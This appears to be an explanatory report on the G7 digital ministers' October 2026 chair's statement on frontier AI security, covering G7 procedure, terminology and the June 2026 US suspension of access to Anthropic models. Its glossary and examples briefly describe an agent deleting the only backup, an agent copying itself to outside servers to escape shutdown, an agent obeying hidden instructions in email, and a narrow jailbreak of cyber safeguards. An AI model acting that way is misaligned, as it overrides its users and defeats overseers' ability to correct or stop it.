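# The G7 digital and technology ministers' meeting of October 2026 on frontier AI safety

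## What is the G7, and what force do its ministers' statements have?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal group of wealthy democracies whose leaders and ministers meet to coordinate policy. Its members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. The group grew out of the 1973 oil crisis. Six countries held the first summit at Rambouillet, near Paris, in 1975 to discuss inflation, recession and oil, and Canada joined a year later. Russia belonged from 1998 until 2014, when the other members excluded it over its annexation of Crimea. The agenda now also covers security, development, the environment and digital technology.

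The G7 began to focus on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023, when Japan held the chair and the group started the Hiroshima AI Process, a framework for developers of advanced AI. On 20 October 2026 the G7's digital and technology ministers met online to discuss the risks of the most capable AI models, and France, as chair, issued a statement afterwards. How binding the statement is depends on how the G7 works and what kind of text its members chose to issue.

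### Members, presidency and tracks

The presidents of the European Council and the European Commission sit with the national leaders at every G7 summit. But the EU does not count as one of the seven and never chairs the group, because it is a bloc of 27 countries and not a single nation (Malay Mail, 2026). *What Does the G7 Do?*, by the American think tank the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), calls the EU a "nonenumerated" member. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists it among the "G7 member countries and regions" in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026). For AI, the EU's participation matters more than what its membership is called, because EU regulations apply directly in France, Germany and Italy, three of the seven countries.

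The presidency changes hands every January. Italy held it in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026, and the United States takes over in 2027. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2026), the presiding country hosts the summit, organises ministers' and experts' meetings, provides the resources and decides which outsiders to invite to the summit. It also sets the agenda, which gives it considerable influence for the year. France made global economic imbalances its priority, and its guests at the summit in Évian-les-Bains, from 15 to 17 June 2026, included Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea. The drawback of this yearly rotation is that a project begun late in one presidency depends on the next chair's interest.

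Below the leaders, the G7's work is divided into "tracks", each under the ministers for one field. France had seven for its 2026 presidency: foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, the digital sector, the environment and home affairs. Almost 60 working groups of officials meet within them. The French Treasury writes in *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* that each track does technical work that feeds the leaders' summit. The leaders' personal envoys, the "sherpas", negotiate policy before the summit. The finance track is the oldest, and its finance ministers and central bank governors meet several times a year, often on the margins of other conferences. The digital track is newer and smaller. Its ministers met in person in Paris on 29 May 2026, and their October meeting followed up on that one and on the Évian summit.

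AI issues can fall under more than one track. If criminals used an AI model to hack a bank, the digital ministers would be concerned with the model, the finance ministers with the bank and the home affairs ministers with the criminals. The French Treasury's plans for the finance track in 2026 included competition in the AI sector and the effects of new technology on financial stability.

### No treaty, no staff, no penalties

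The G7 has no founding treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts it with the United Nations and NATO, which have charters and secretariats, and the French Foreign Ministry says it has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members". The G7 therefore has no inspectors to check whether countries keep their word, no office of its own to collect reports of AI incidents, and no court or fine for a government that goes back on a commitment. It makes joint decisions by consensus, so any one member can block a sentence in a joint statement.

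A promise made at a G7 meeting therefore takes effect only when somebody with legal power acts on it. A government may pass a law, spend money or instruct an agency. Several governments may also hand the job to a body with its own staff, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). This has sometimes worked well. The French Foreign Ministry credits the G7 with creating the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the international standards against money laundering, and with furthering the 2021 agreement on international taxation. In 2024 the members agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion, to be repaid from the profits on frozen Russian assets.

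G7 members have also publicly failed to agree. At the 2017 summit, President Donald Trump refused to commit the United States to the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the other members could only note the American position separately in the final text.

Observers disagree about how often G7 governments keep their promises. The G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that collects and studies G7 documents, holds that governments carry out at home what their leaders promise at summits. CFR cites critics who say the G7 often fails to follow through. In 2025 the American foreign policy scholars Victor Cha, John Hamre and John Ikenberry proposed a permanent secretariat as part of a wider reform, according to a G7 Research Group survey of the debate before the Évian summit. The G7 still had no secretariat in June 2026.

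### Three kinds of text and what each commits a government to

The opening words of a G7 text usually show in whose name it was issued. Leaders' statements are issued in the name of the heads of state and government. For example, the *G7 Leaders' Statement on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026) begins "We, the Leaders of the G7". *G7/8 Documents by Type, 1975–2024* (Warren and Koch, 2025) counts a leaders' text as a communiqué, whatever its title, if all the leaders negotiated it, agreed on it by consensus and issued it at a summit. By that definition, the leaders produced 232 communiqués in fifty years.

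A leaders' text has the most force of the three because a head of government can give orders across ministries, which a digital minister cannot. At the Évian summit, for example, the leaders committed in a joint statement to having finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts assess how the most advanced AI models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). This is still only a political commitment, but it specifies who must do the work.

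A ministerial declaration is the equivalent for one policy field. The G7 *Ministerial Declaration on Digital & Technology* (2026), from the Paris meeting in May, opens "We, the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers", and Japan's ministry recorded that the meeting adopted it as its outcome document. The declaration followed months of negotiation, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). A government that adopts such a text takes on no legal duty, but it accepts the wording as a common position, and the other members can hold it to that position in later talks.

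In the passage on AI risks, the ministers "recognize" that malicious people may misuse AI models, "acknowledge" the Hiroshima AI Process and "commend" its revised reporting framework. These verbs oblige no one to do anything new. The ministers make only a few firmer promises: to start discussions on making different methods of AI risk assessment easier to compare, to continue expert talks on detecting AI-generated content, and to keep aligning efforts through existing programmes, such as one for AI in Africa. The passage names no sum of money and puts no duty on any AI company.

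A chair's statement, or chair's summary, is weaker still. The presiding country writes it to summarize the discussion, and Warren and Koch note that the chair may include views that not every participant shared. A text from Canada's 2025 presidency, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, accordingly refers to the leaders in the third person: "G7 Leaders reiterated their commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East." A government that attended has not adopted the words and can later say that they were the chair's. The text is still useful as evidence of what the participants discussed, and it can help prepare a joint declaration. The ministers' meeting of 20 October 2026 produced a text of this kind.

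A chair's text does not always mean, though, that a negotiation failed. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, found that the host leader issued a summary of the discussion at each of the five summits from 2002 to 2006. She knew of no summit at which the leaders had prepared a declaration, failed to agree on it and issued a summary instead. Some meetings produce both a statement and a chair's summary, as the foreign ministers' meeting in New York did in September 2026, when the statement was on the Bab al-Mandab strait (G7 Research Group, *What's New in the G7*).

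Neither the 2025 nor the 2026 summit ended with a single communiqué covering the whole agenda, which CFR takes as a sign of deepening divisions over policy. The leaders still agreed on some subjects, and the French research institute IDDRI counted nine consensus documents from Évian in *The G7 delivered, and displayed its limitations* (2026). So the form of a text shows how far it binds the members, but it is poor evidence of why they chose that form.

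### The basic terms

The debate on AI risk uses words from computer security and AI research, some of which have a narrower meaning than in everyday speech. All the examples below except the first are simple illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier AI | The most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time | The models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at their release in June 2026 |
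| AI agent | An AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using software tools, with little human direction | A model that receives a bug report, finds the faulty code, rewrites it and runs the tests |
| Misuse | Deliberate use of an AI system by a person or group to cause harm | A gang uses a model to write a program that locks a hospital's files for ransom |
| Unintended behaviour | Action by an AI system that neither its developer nor its user wanted | An agent with the task of freeing disk space deletes the only backup |
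| Loss of control | A situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system | An agent has copied itself to outside servers, and its operators cannot shut down every copy |
| Software vulnerability | A flaw in a program that an attacker can use to make it do something its makers meant to prevent | A login page lets in anyone who types a certain string of characters |
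| Unauthorized access | Entry into a computer system without permission; the usual Japanese legal and press term for an intrusion | An outsider opens a firm's customer database with a stolen password |

A model that counts as "frontier AI" one summer may be ordinary by the next. The American AI company Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most powerful models, on 9 June 2026, according to *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026) in the Danish newspaper B.T. A rule written for "frontier AI" therefore covers different products from year to year unless it fixes a threshold.

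Misuse and unintended behaviour differ in where the fault lies. In misuse, the model does what a person with bad intentions asked, and the developer can respond by making the model refuse such requests or by restricting access. With unintended behaviour, the user may be innocent, and the developer needs to address the problem through how it builds, tests and supervises the model. Loss of control is the extreme case of unintended behaviour, in which people can no longer correct the model. Misuse and unintended behaviour can also occur together, for instance when a criminal sets an agent to attack one company and the agent also damages others the criminal didn't choose.

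Unauthorized access is a much broader term than AI misuse. An intruder with a stolen password needs neither an AI model nor a software vulnerability, so a rise in intrusions is not by itself evidence that attackers are using AI.

### "AI safety" and "AI security"

Specialists usually use "AI safety" to mean preventing harm from an AI system's own behaviour, including accidents and loss of control. They usually use "AI security" to mean protection against people who attack the model, steal it or use it as a weapon. Official usage does not follow this distinction. The May declaration has the heading "Promoting Secure AI", and its passages on AI call the technology "secure, responsible and trustworthy" but never "safe", which the ministers used only when writing about children online. The British government's web page for the same text, *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026),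 however, lists the first group of commitments as "AI safety".

The October meeting shows the same overlap. Its agenda item was "AI security", but the Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair's statement covered unintended behaviour and possible loss of control as well as misuse. A specialist would class the first two as safety issues. A G7 text with "security" in its title may therefore still cover accidents.

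Translation causes some of the confusion between "safety" and "security". French *sécurité* covers much of the meaning of both words. The English title of the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) uses two nouns where the French title uses one. In Japanese, 春夏冬 uses *anzen*, the everyday word for "safe", for the May theme of "secure AI".

Politics explains some of the remaining differences in wording. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and weapons, and that the institute would not work on bias or free speech. "Security" also suits governments that want to promote the AI industry, because it suggests defence against enemies more than regulation of companies. The May declaration promises a "pro-innovation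 approach" to AI risks. "Safety" remains the natural word for governments that want to stress accidents and developers' duties. Institutions with different names can still do the same job. In October 2026 Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026), under which the UK AI Security Institute cooperates with the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

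## What did the ministers agree on 20 October 2026?

The ministers adopted no joint text on 20 October. They discussed the security of frontier AI, and France then issued a chair's statement about the discussion. According to the statement, the G7 members need a coordinated approach to the risks of frontier AI models. The ministers also considered creating a dedicated group of senior officials but did not decide whether to do so.

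The most detailed account of the meeting is by 春夏冬, who worked from documents that Japan's communications ministry published the next day. One of them is a provisional Japanese translation of the chair's statement, whose title roughly means "Chair's Statement of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting on the Security of Frontier AI Models". English phrases taken from this translation may differ a little from France's wording. A translator could easily confuse "considered" with "explored", but is much less likely to present a decision as an option.

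### Who took part

France's minister for AI and digital affairs hosted the meeting online. Anne Le Henanff held that office when the ministers met in Paris in May, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Adopts Common Principles to Protect Minors over Internet Use* (2026). All seven member countries, the EU and the OECD took part in October. Fujii Hisayuki, Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, represented Japan, which had sent a state minister, one rank lower, to Paris. The higher rank may reflect greater concern in Tokyo, but an online meeting also takes far less of a minister's time than a trip to France.

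The agenda had two items, "AI security" and the protection of young people online, and the chair's statement covers only the first. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea joined as guests for the item on young people, but only the G7 members and the OECD discussed AI security.

France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and talks on launching it are to follow. Fujii described Japan's efforts to improve digital literacy among people of all ages, as part of its response to false information and online abuse. French and Japanese officials discussed both agenda items again in Tokyo on 5 November, along with mobile networks and quantum technology, according to 日本時事新聞's *日仏ICT政策協議、約1年11か月ぶりに東京で開催 AIセキュリティや量子技術を議論* (2026).

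### Benefits and risks in the chair's statement

The statement starts with the benefits of AI. Rapid progress and large-scale use in important fields could bring "transformative opportunities": higher productivity, better public services, and advances, especially in science and medicine. It then turns to the risks of "frontier AI models", a term that in the statement covers both models and the systems built on them.

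It divides these risks into two groups. The first is risks from cybersecurity problems and from unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control. The second is misuse by malicious actors, particularly for malicious cyber activity and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. 春夏冬's summary does not include nuclear weapons, which are usually on that list in AI policy documents.

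Cybersecurity comes up in both groups, probably because a model can be either the target of an attack or the tool for one. Thieves could break into a developer's servers and copy a model, or a gang could misuse a model to break into a bank. The two problems need different measures, because a developer can guard its servers perfectly and still unknowingly sell access to a criminal.

春夏冬 reports no ranking of these dangers and no estimate of how likely each one is. It also mentions no particular attack, including the 2026 intrusions into Japanese companies' systems. The meeting took place during that wave of intrusions, but on this evidence the statement addresses classes of risk and is not a response to events in Japan.

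The French presidency also recognized that frontier AI models cross borders in their development, use and effects, so that their opportunities and risks are "inherently global". The ministers took continued development for granted and discussed how to manage it. 春夏冬 notes that the G7 discussion did not start from the position that the world should stop building such models for now. By contrast, Communist members of Japan's parliament have asked their government to call on other countries to pause or ban the development of the most advanced AI.

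### What developers could do, and when

According to the statement, the discussion showed that the members' domestic approaches are converging. The ministers then discussed measures that providers of frontier AI models could take to identify, assess and reduce risks at every stage of a model's development, expressly including the time before and after its deployment and release to the market.

The most substantial part of this passage is its inclusion of the earlier stage, because some risks are hard to undo after release. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy, and the developer can't recall it. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can correct mistakes more easily, since it can watch for abuse, change the safeguards or withdraw the model. Even then, testing before release might reveal a dangerous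 ability while no customer can use it.

The ministers discussed measures that providers "could" take. 春夏冬's account mentions no required tests, no level of risk at which a company must withhold a model, and no authority that would check compliance. A developer could follow these measures by testing a model with outside experts for months or by running a few checks of its own in the week before launch.

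Some of the wording resembles the EU's AI Act, in which "provider" and "placing on the market" are standard terms. That would make the passage easy for France, Germany and Italy to accept, since the Act already binds companies there. The Act creates no similar duty in the United States, Japan, Canada or Britain.

### Sharing information on risks and incidents

The other main element of the statement is information sharing. It says that G7 members need a "coordinated and convergent" approach to understanding and identifying risks and incidents related to frontier AI models, and to sharing information about them.

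The two adjectives mean different things. Governments can coordinate by sharing what they know and planning a response together, even if their methods differ widely. They converge when their methods become more alike. Suppose an AI agent in Canada deletes a customer's files against instructions, and a similar agent in Italy does the same a week later. If Canada records a safety incident and Italy records an ordinary software fault, officials may never notice that they have the same problem. They would need to roughly agree on what counts as an incident before sharing information could help much.

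The statement, as 春夏冬 describes it, contains no such common definition. It also leaves open whether companies would have to give governments the information, though its wording suggests that sharing would be voluntary. It recommends using the work of national agencies and international bodies "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and independent experts. It lists, among others, a network of government AI testers, several standards organizations, an OECD working group and the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process. All of these already exist, and the statement proposes no new agency to collect reports.

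The participants also stressed the "unique role" that the G7 could play as a place for like-minded countries to coordinate on the security of frontier AI. This emphasis is somewhat at odds with the view that the risks are inherently global. A small group of allies can share sensitive information more easily than a large, divided one, which is a good reason to begin there. But China, home to several major AI developers, is not a member. India and South Korea, which joined the same online meeting for the item on young people, did not take part in the discussion of AI security.

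### A high-level group, as an option

The statement's most specific idea for the G7 itself is a dedicated high-level group. The G7's work on AI security is spread across its existing digital, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs tracks. The group would help them coordinate, including when a serious and fast-moving development in frontier AI affects several at once.

No one has decided to set up the group. It was one of several possible ways of strengthening coordination that the members "were able to consider". 春夏冬 stresses this point, and reports no membership, chair, budget or starting date. The account does not mention the other options, so it is hard to tell whether the members preferred the group or it was just the easiest option to describe.

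Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, had discussed a more ambitious idea with his G7 counterparts a month earlier. *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (Karadeglija, 2026) reported on 22 September that they had spoken that day about establishing an international organization to tackle AI safety. Such an organization could have its own experts and programme of work, whereas a group of senior officials would mostly connect people who already work for their governments. 春夏冬's account does not link the October option to Solomon's talks. The option may have grown out of them, or it may have come from officials who simply wanted the existing channels to work better together.

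### What Japan offered

Fujii told the meeting that it was very important for the G7 to deepen its discussion of frontier AI models. He described the Hiroshima AI Process as a common foundation for international AI governance and said it needed to respond nimbly to new risks and technical progress. He then offered three contributions from Japan.

The first was cooperation on safety, including risk assessment and information sharing, with the other G7 countries, the OECD and others. Of the three, this is the most closely connected to the chair's statement. A joint assessment might, for example, let Japanese and British testers compare their results on the same model. Fujii's offer, as 春夏冬 reports it, includes no specific project, sum of money or date.

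Fujii's second offer was to use the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group to spread the G7's values more widely. Governments that support the spirit of the process can join the group voluntarily. It began in May 2024 and had 70 members, including the EU, by August 2026. It could help with the G7's small size, since it reaches many countries that were not at the October meeting. But a government can join without having a frontier AI developer in its country, and 春夏冬 doubts that a larger membership alone will improve reporting practices.

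Japan's third contribution was to build a "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" ecosystem with like-minded countries and countries of the Global South. This is partly industrial policy. Japan has been making its case region by region, and in talks with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) it promoted "vertical AI" (AI for particular industries) and "physical AI" (AI that controls robots and other machines). Such projects could spread good safety practice along with the products, but they could also greatly increase Japanese exports while doing very little to address loss of control.

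The chair's statement also suited Japan because it treats the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched, and the ministers' May declaration as the foundation for further cooperation. 春夏冬 argues that a new international institution would have started a contest over its design and leadership, whereas building on existing work lets Japan bring along a framework it already runs. This is a reasonable account of Japan's interest, but it doesn't show that Japan argued for this outcome at the meeting or that other members chose it for Japan's sake.

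### Is "agreed" the right word?

"Agreed" can mean that ministers approved a text, promised to do something, or only held the same opinion. The evidence for the May meeting supports the first two meanings. The British government wrote in its notice that the G7 declaration "was agreed" in Paris, and the ministers wrote in the G7 text, "We committed to a comprehensive and responsible approach" to digital technologies.

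春夏冬 never says that the ministers "agreed" on anything in October. The account uses weaker verbs, several of which have no named person or government as their subject.

| Subject | What happened, as 春夏冬 reports it | Who did it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits of AI | Emphasized | Participants, none named |
| Global nature of frontier AI | Recognized | The French presidency |
| Measures by developers | Discussed | Ministers and representatives |
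| Coordinated approach to risks and incidents | Described as necessary | The chair, in its statement |
| The G7's "unique role" | Emphasized | Participants, none named |
| Work of existing bodies | Described as useful | The chair, in its statement |
| High-level group | Considered as one option | G7 members |

The row on the global nature of frontier AI is an example of the difference. France recognized this global nature as holder of the presidency, so the sentence commits only France. The other members probably agree, but the lack of a recorded objection does not prove it, because a chair can leave disagreements out of its own summary.

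According to the statement, the ministers explored ways to strengthen cooperation, so it is accurate to say they "discussed closer cooperation". It is fair to infer that they broadly shared that aim, since governments would hardly spend a meeting on it if they opposed it. But the headline "Ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation" would be only partly right, because it would suggest a joint promise to most readers, and 春夏冬's account contains no evidence of one. It would be wrong to say that the ministers "agreed to create a high-level group". The Australian technology site iTnews used a stronger verb for the Évian summit, with a headline saying that leaders "vow" closer ties, and that verb was suitable because the leaders had issued a joint statement.

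### The claim about rapid reporting

春夏冬's account does not support the further claim that the ministers discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks and a rapid response to them. The closest passage is about sharing information on risks and incidents. Such sharing can be slow and voluntary, whereas rapid reporting usually means that someone has to notify an authority soon after an attack, often within a fixed number of hours. The passage is also about incidents related to frontier AI models, so it would not cover a break-in that didn't involve AI.

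The account mentions speed, but in other contexts. The high-level group might be useful if a serious development in frontier AI moved fast, and Fujii wanted the Hiroshima AI Process to respond quickly to new risks. A journalist could have combined these remarks with the statement's concern about malicious cyber activity to produce "rapid reporting of and response to cyberattacks". Ministers may also have discussed reporting without France including it in the statement, or mentioned it to the press afterwards.

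春夏冬 does not mention a plan for faster reporting of cyberattacks, which is some evidence that the ministers did not agree on one. The article is detailed enough to reproduce the four channels from a footnote, and such a plan would have been bigger news, above all in Japan. The omission does not prove that there was no agreement, since the article summarizes the statement and does not reprint it. Evidence for the claim would have to come from the statement's text or a participant's remarks. Even a reliable report that the ministers had discussed the idea would not show that they had chosen a deadline or decided who should report to whom.

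## Why did frontier AI reach the ministers' agenda in 2026?

In December 2025 the G7's digital ministers treated AI mainly as a source of economic growth, but by October 2026 they were discussing how people might lose control of it. Their focus began to shift in May, when they made security the first priority of their declaration. In June, a dispute over who could use the newest American models made frontier AI a matter for heads of government. Public alarm about AI grew in September, a few weeks before the ministers met again.

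### Montréal, December 2025: AI for growth

The ministers for industry, digital affairs and technology met in Montréal on 9 December 2025, near the end of Canada's presidency. The "Artificial Intelligence for Growth" section of the G7's Montréal declaration (2025) is mostly about getting companies, especially small ones, to use AI. Canada had published a blueprint with examples from different industries and a toolkit to help small firms use AI responsibly. The ministers also wanted to connect businesses with students who have AI skills, and had started a network of the officials who lead AI work in their public services.

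The ministers saw shortages of talent and skills, and a lack of trust, as the obstacles to adopting AI. They wanted to increase trust through "sector-specific and risk-based approaches", but largely so that more people would adopt the technology. The declaration never mentions frontier AI, criminals misusing a model or a model escaping human control. Its cybersecurity passage covers products such as routers and network cameras, and most of its other uses of "security" concern supply chains and research.

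Governments were already working on AI risks, and Britain had set up a testing institute two years earlier, but the ministers didn't make those risks a theme of their joint text.

### Paris, May 2026: "Promoting Secure AI"

The G7's Paris declaration (2026) makes secure AI "priority 1" and adoption "priority 2". The numbering makes the change look bigger than it was, since the G7 also promises in the same sentence "particular emphasis" on open AI and on adoption by small firms, "while ensuring that AI is secure".

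The part on secure AI goes well beyond the Montréal text. The ministers recognized that AI systems and models "may introduce and be subject to certain risks", and gave design flaws and cybersecurity vulnerabilities as examples. An AI agent that writes code for a bank could introduce a vulnerability into the bank's software. An agent that reads the bank's email could be subject to an attack if someone hid instructions in a message and the agent followed them. A design flaw can create risk even without an attacker, for example if the bank's engineers let the agent approve payments without a human check.

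"Design flaws" is also the closest the ministers came in May to the idea of a model acting against its makers' wishes. The phrase is mild because it suggests an ordinary engineering fault that somebody can find and repair. Researchers who worry about loss of control are more concerned with behaviour that nobody designed and that tests may miss.

The ministers then discussed the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for developing chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. The October chair's statement has the same list, which has omitted nuclear weapons since at least May.

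As a remedy, the ministers promised talks on making "AI risk assessment frameworks" easier to compare. These frameworks set out which dangers a developer tests for, how it measures them, and what results would lead it to add safeguards or hold a model back. Suppose two companies rate a model's cyber risk as "high". One may mean that the model helps a beginner write harmful code, while the other may mean that it can break into a company's network on its own. A government that reads both reports can't tell which model is more dangerous. The talks were to include the OECD and members of an international network of government AI testers. But the ministers aimed only for "mutual understanding and comparability", which would leave each country and company with its own method.

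They promised to start these talks "under France's G7 presidency", so France had until the end of the year to begin them. The October meeting was partly a result of that promise, and France would have had a reason to bring AI risk back to the G7 in the autumn even without the dispute in June.

### The June dispute over access

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the US government cut off foreign access to the most advanced American models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the order at 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic switched the models off for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because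 it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

Both models are very good at finding security flaws in software, which helps defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them. Anthropic had therefore built safeguards into Fable 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a technique for getting around such safeguards, although the order gave no details. The company reviewed a demonstration and found that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The jailbreak was narrow, and according to Anthropic no tester had found a "universal" one, which would unlock a wide range of the model's cyber abilities.

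Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but it had let the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute test the safeguards before the launch. It did not dispute that a government should be able to block an unsafe model, but objected that this order did not come from a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases.

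Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called the order an unprecedented use of export-control law. That law governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had extended it to people who only use a model. The order applied to all foreign nationals, so a Canadian hospital lost access just as a Chinese intelligence agency would have.

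### "Trusted partners" at Évian

The G7 leaders arrived in Évian three days later. At the opening dinner on 15 June, representatives of several countries asked Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to the best American models, according to The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a 'trusted partners' route to America's top AI models*. A diplomat quoted in Michael West Media's *G7 debate trusted partners access to cutting-edge US AI* said the partners could be countries or companies. The choice mattered because any Italian bank might qualify if Italy were a partner, whereas a scheme limited to companies would let Washington choose them one by one.

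President Emmanuel Macron planned to push for European access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026). European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued that access would serve both Europe and the United States. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told reporters, according to The National (2026). If European banks can't use the best tools to find their own weaknesses, an attack on them could also hurt American banks.

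The G7 leaders discussed AI with company heads over a working lunch on 17 June. Bitter (2026) writes in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that this was the first time chief executives of AI companies had attended a working session with G7 leaders. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic attended, along with the heads of smaller firms such as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Every G7 member had a company at the lunch, which Bitter takes as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on the United States.

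At the lunch, Amodei and Hassabis proposed that the United States lead a coalition of countries in setting common rules for AI. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this to two anonymous people who spoke to CNBC. Amodei wanted the countries to jointly restrict sales of AI chips to China and agree on how to control access to the strongest models, according to Quartz (2026). Altman proposed an international forum for testing. Canada supported the idea of a coalition, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

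In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that democratic countries would work out safety standards together, led by the United States, and that the standards could be a "pathway" to continued access to frontier models. This bargain would have suited Anthropic, because agreed rules are easier to plan around than a sudden order. Limits on chip exports would also have held back the companies' Chinese competitors. The other governments had more reason to hesitate, since the United States had just cut them off and would now lead the coalition.

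### What the leaders asked for

The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) was much more cautious about frontier AI than the talk around it. It deals mainly with energy, trade and economic imbalances, and only one paragraph covers frontier AI. In that paragraph, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with financial supervisors, large financial institutions and technology companies. iTnews overstated this request by describing it as an assessment.

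The leaders also asked the G7 cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices, "as appropriate". This group consists of cyber specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, so the leaders gave both tasks to the finance track rather than the digital ministers. But they also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the G7's existing groups. The high-level group raised as an option in October would serve much the same purpose.

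The finance track has since planned exercises on AI risks, as EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported in mid-October.

The statement does not mention trusted partners or access to models. The United States may have kept the subject out, or the talks may have been at too early a stage. Bitter quotes another commitment from Évian, to "impartial evaluations and common standards" in assessing AI models, which is closer to the digital ministers' concerns.

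Frontier AI did not dominate the summit. Bitter found that the digital share of the leaders' commitments fell from its 2025 level of 47%, largely because the leaders made many more commitments overall and had wars and economic problems to deal with.

### How the dispute ended

The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a deal with Anthropic alone. The week before, it had let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter, described by Frenkel and Swanson, that it no longer needed a licence. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to it. Lutnick reserved the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

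Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5, its most powerful model, only to US-based organisations that the federal government had approved, Newsday reported. A Commission spokesperson said that day that the EU was still seeking access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected organisations. In the meantime, the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber model, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

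Macron had said at Évian that he expected progress on access within weeks, according to Euronext. Users in allied countries did regain access to Fable 5 in that time, but on terms that Washington had agreed with the company and could withdraw. Sobhan (2026) writes in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that some European lawmakers called this power a "kill switch". The problem also affected OpenAI, which had limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the US government's request.

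The deal also affects which governments learn about attacks. If Anthropic discovers that a criminal has used its model against a Japanese manufacturer, it has promised to tell the US government. The reported terms don't include a promise to tell the Japanese government, which would have to rely on the US government or Anthropic for a warning. An agreement among G7 governments to share information could close that gap.

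### Canada's proposal and the partnership with Britain

In September the discussion moved from access to control. Warnings that AI could endanger humanity had caused worldwide alarm, as Karadeglija reported. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, called together ministers from like-minded countries on 18 September. Three days later Prime Minister Mark Carney signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, launched at the United Nations General Assembly.

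On 22 September, Solomon discussed with his G7 counterparts a proposed "technology stability board" that would evaluate AI models before their release. A week earlier, Carney had said that a body like the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired, would make sense. That board brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators to watch for threats to the world's financial system. It can recommend rules but can't enforce them, and it leaves national authorities to inspect individual banks.

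Solomon's board would go further than the Financial Stability Board, on which it is modelled, by examining the products themselves. For that it would need skilled testers, secure computers and the cooperation of companies, most of them American. Deciding what happens if a model fails would be harder. With only the Financial Stability Board's powers, the new board could publish a warning or advise governments, but it could not stop a release.

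Canada took a smaller, more practical step on 13 October, a week before the G7 meeting, by renewing its AI security partnership with Britain. The renewal came during a visit by Solomon to London, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). The two countries had first announced the partnership in May 2024 as one on the science of AI safety.

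The Cabinet Office lists three areas of work. The governments will develop compatible standards for AI security, so that each can recognize practices that meet the other's standards. They will improve information sharing and send sensitive reports through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand that had issued a joint warning about AI and cyberattacks in June. The governments' experts will regularly discuss the abilities and risks of frontier models and ways of testing them. The governments will only "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated tests.

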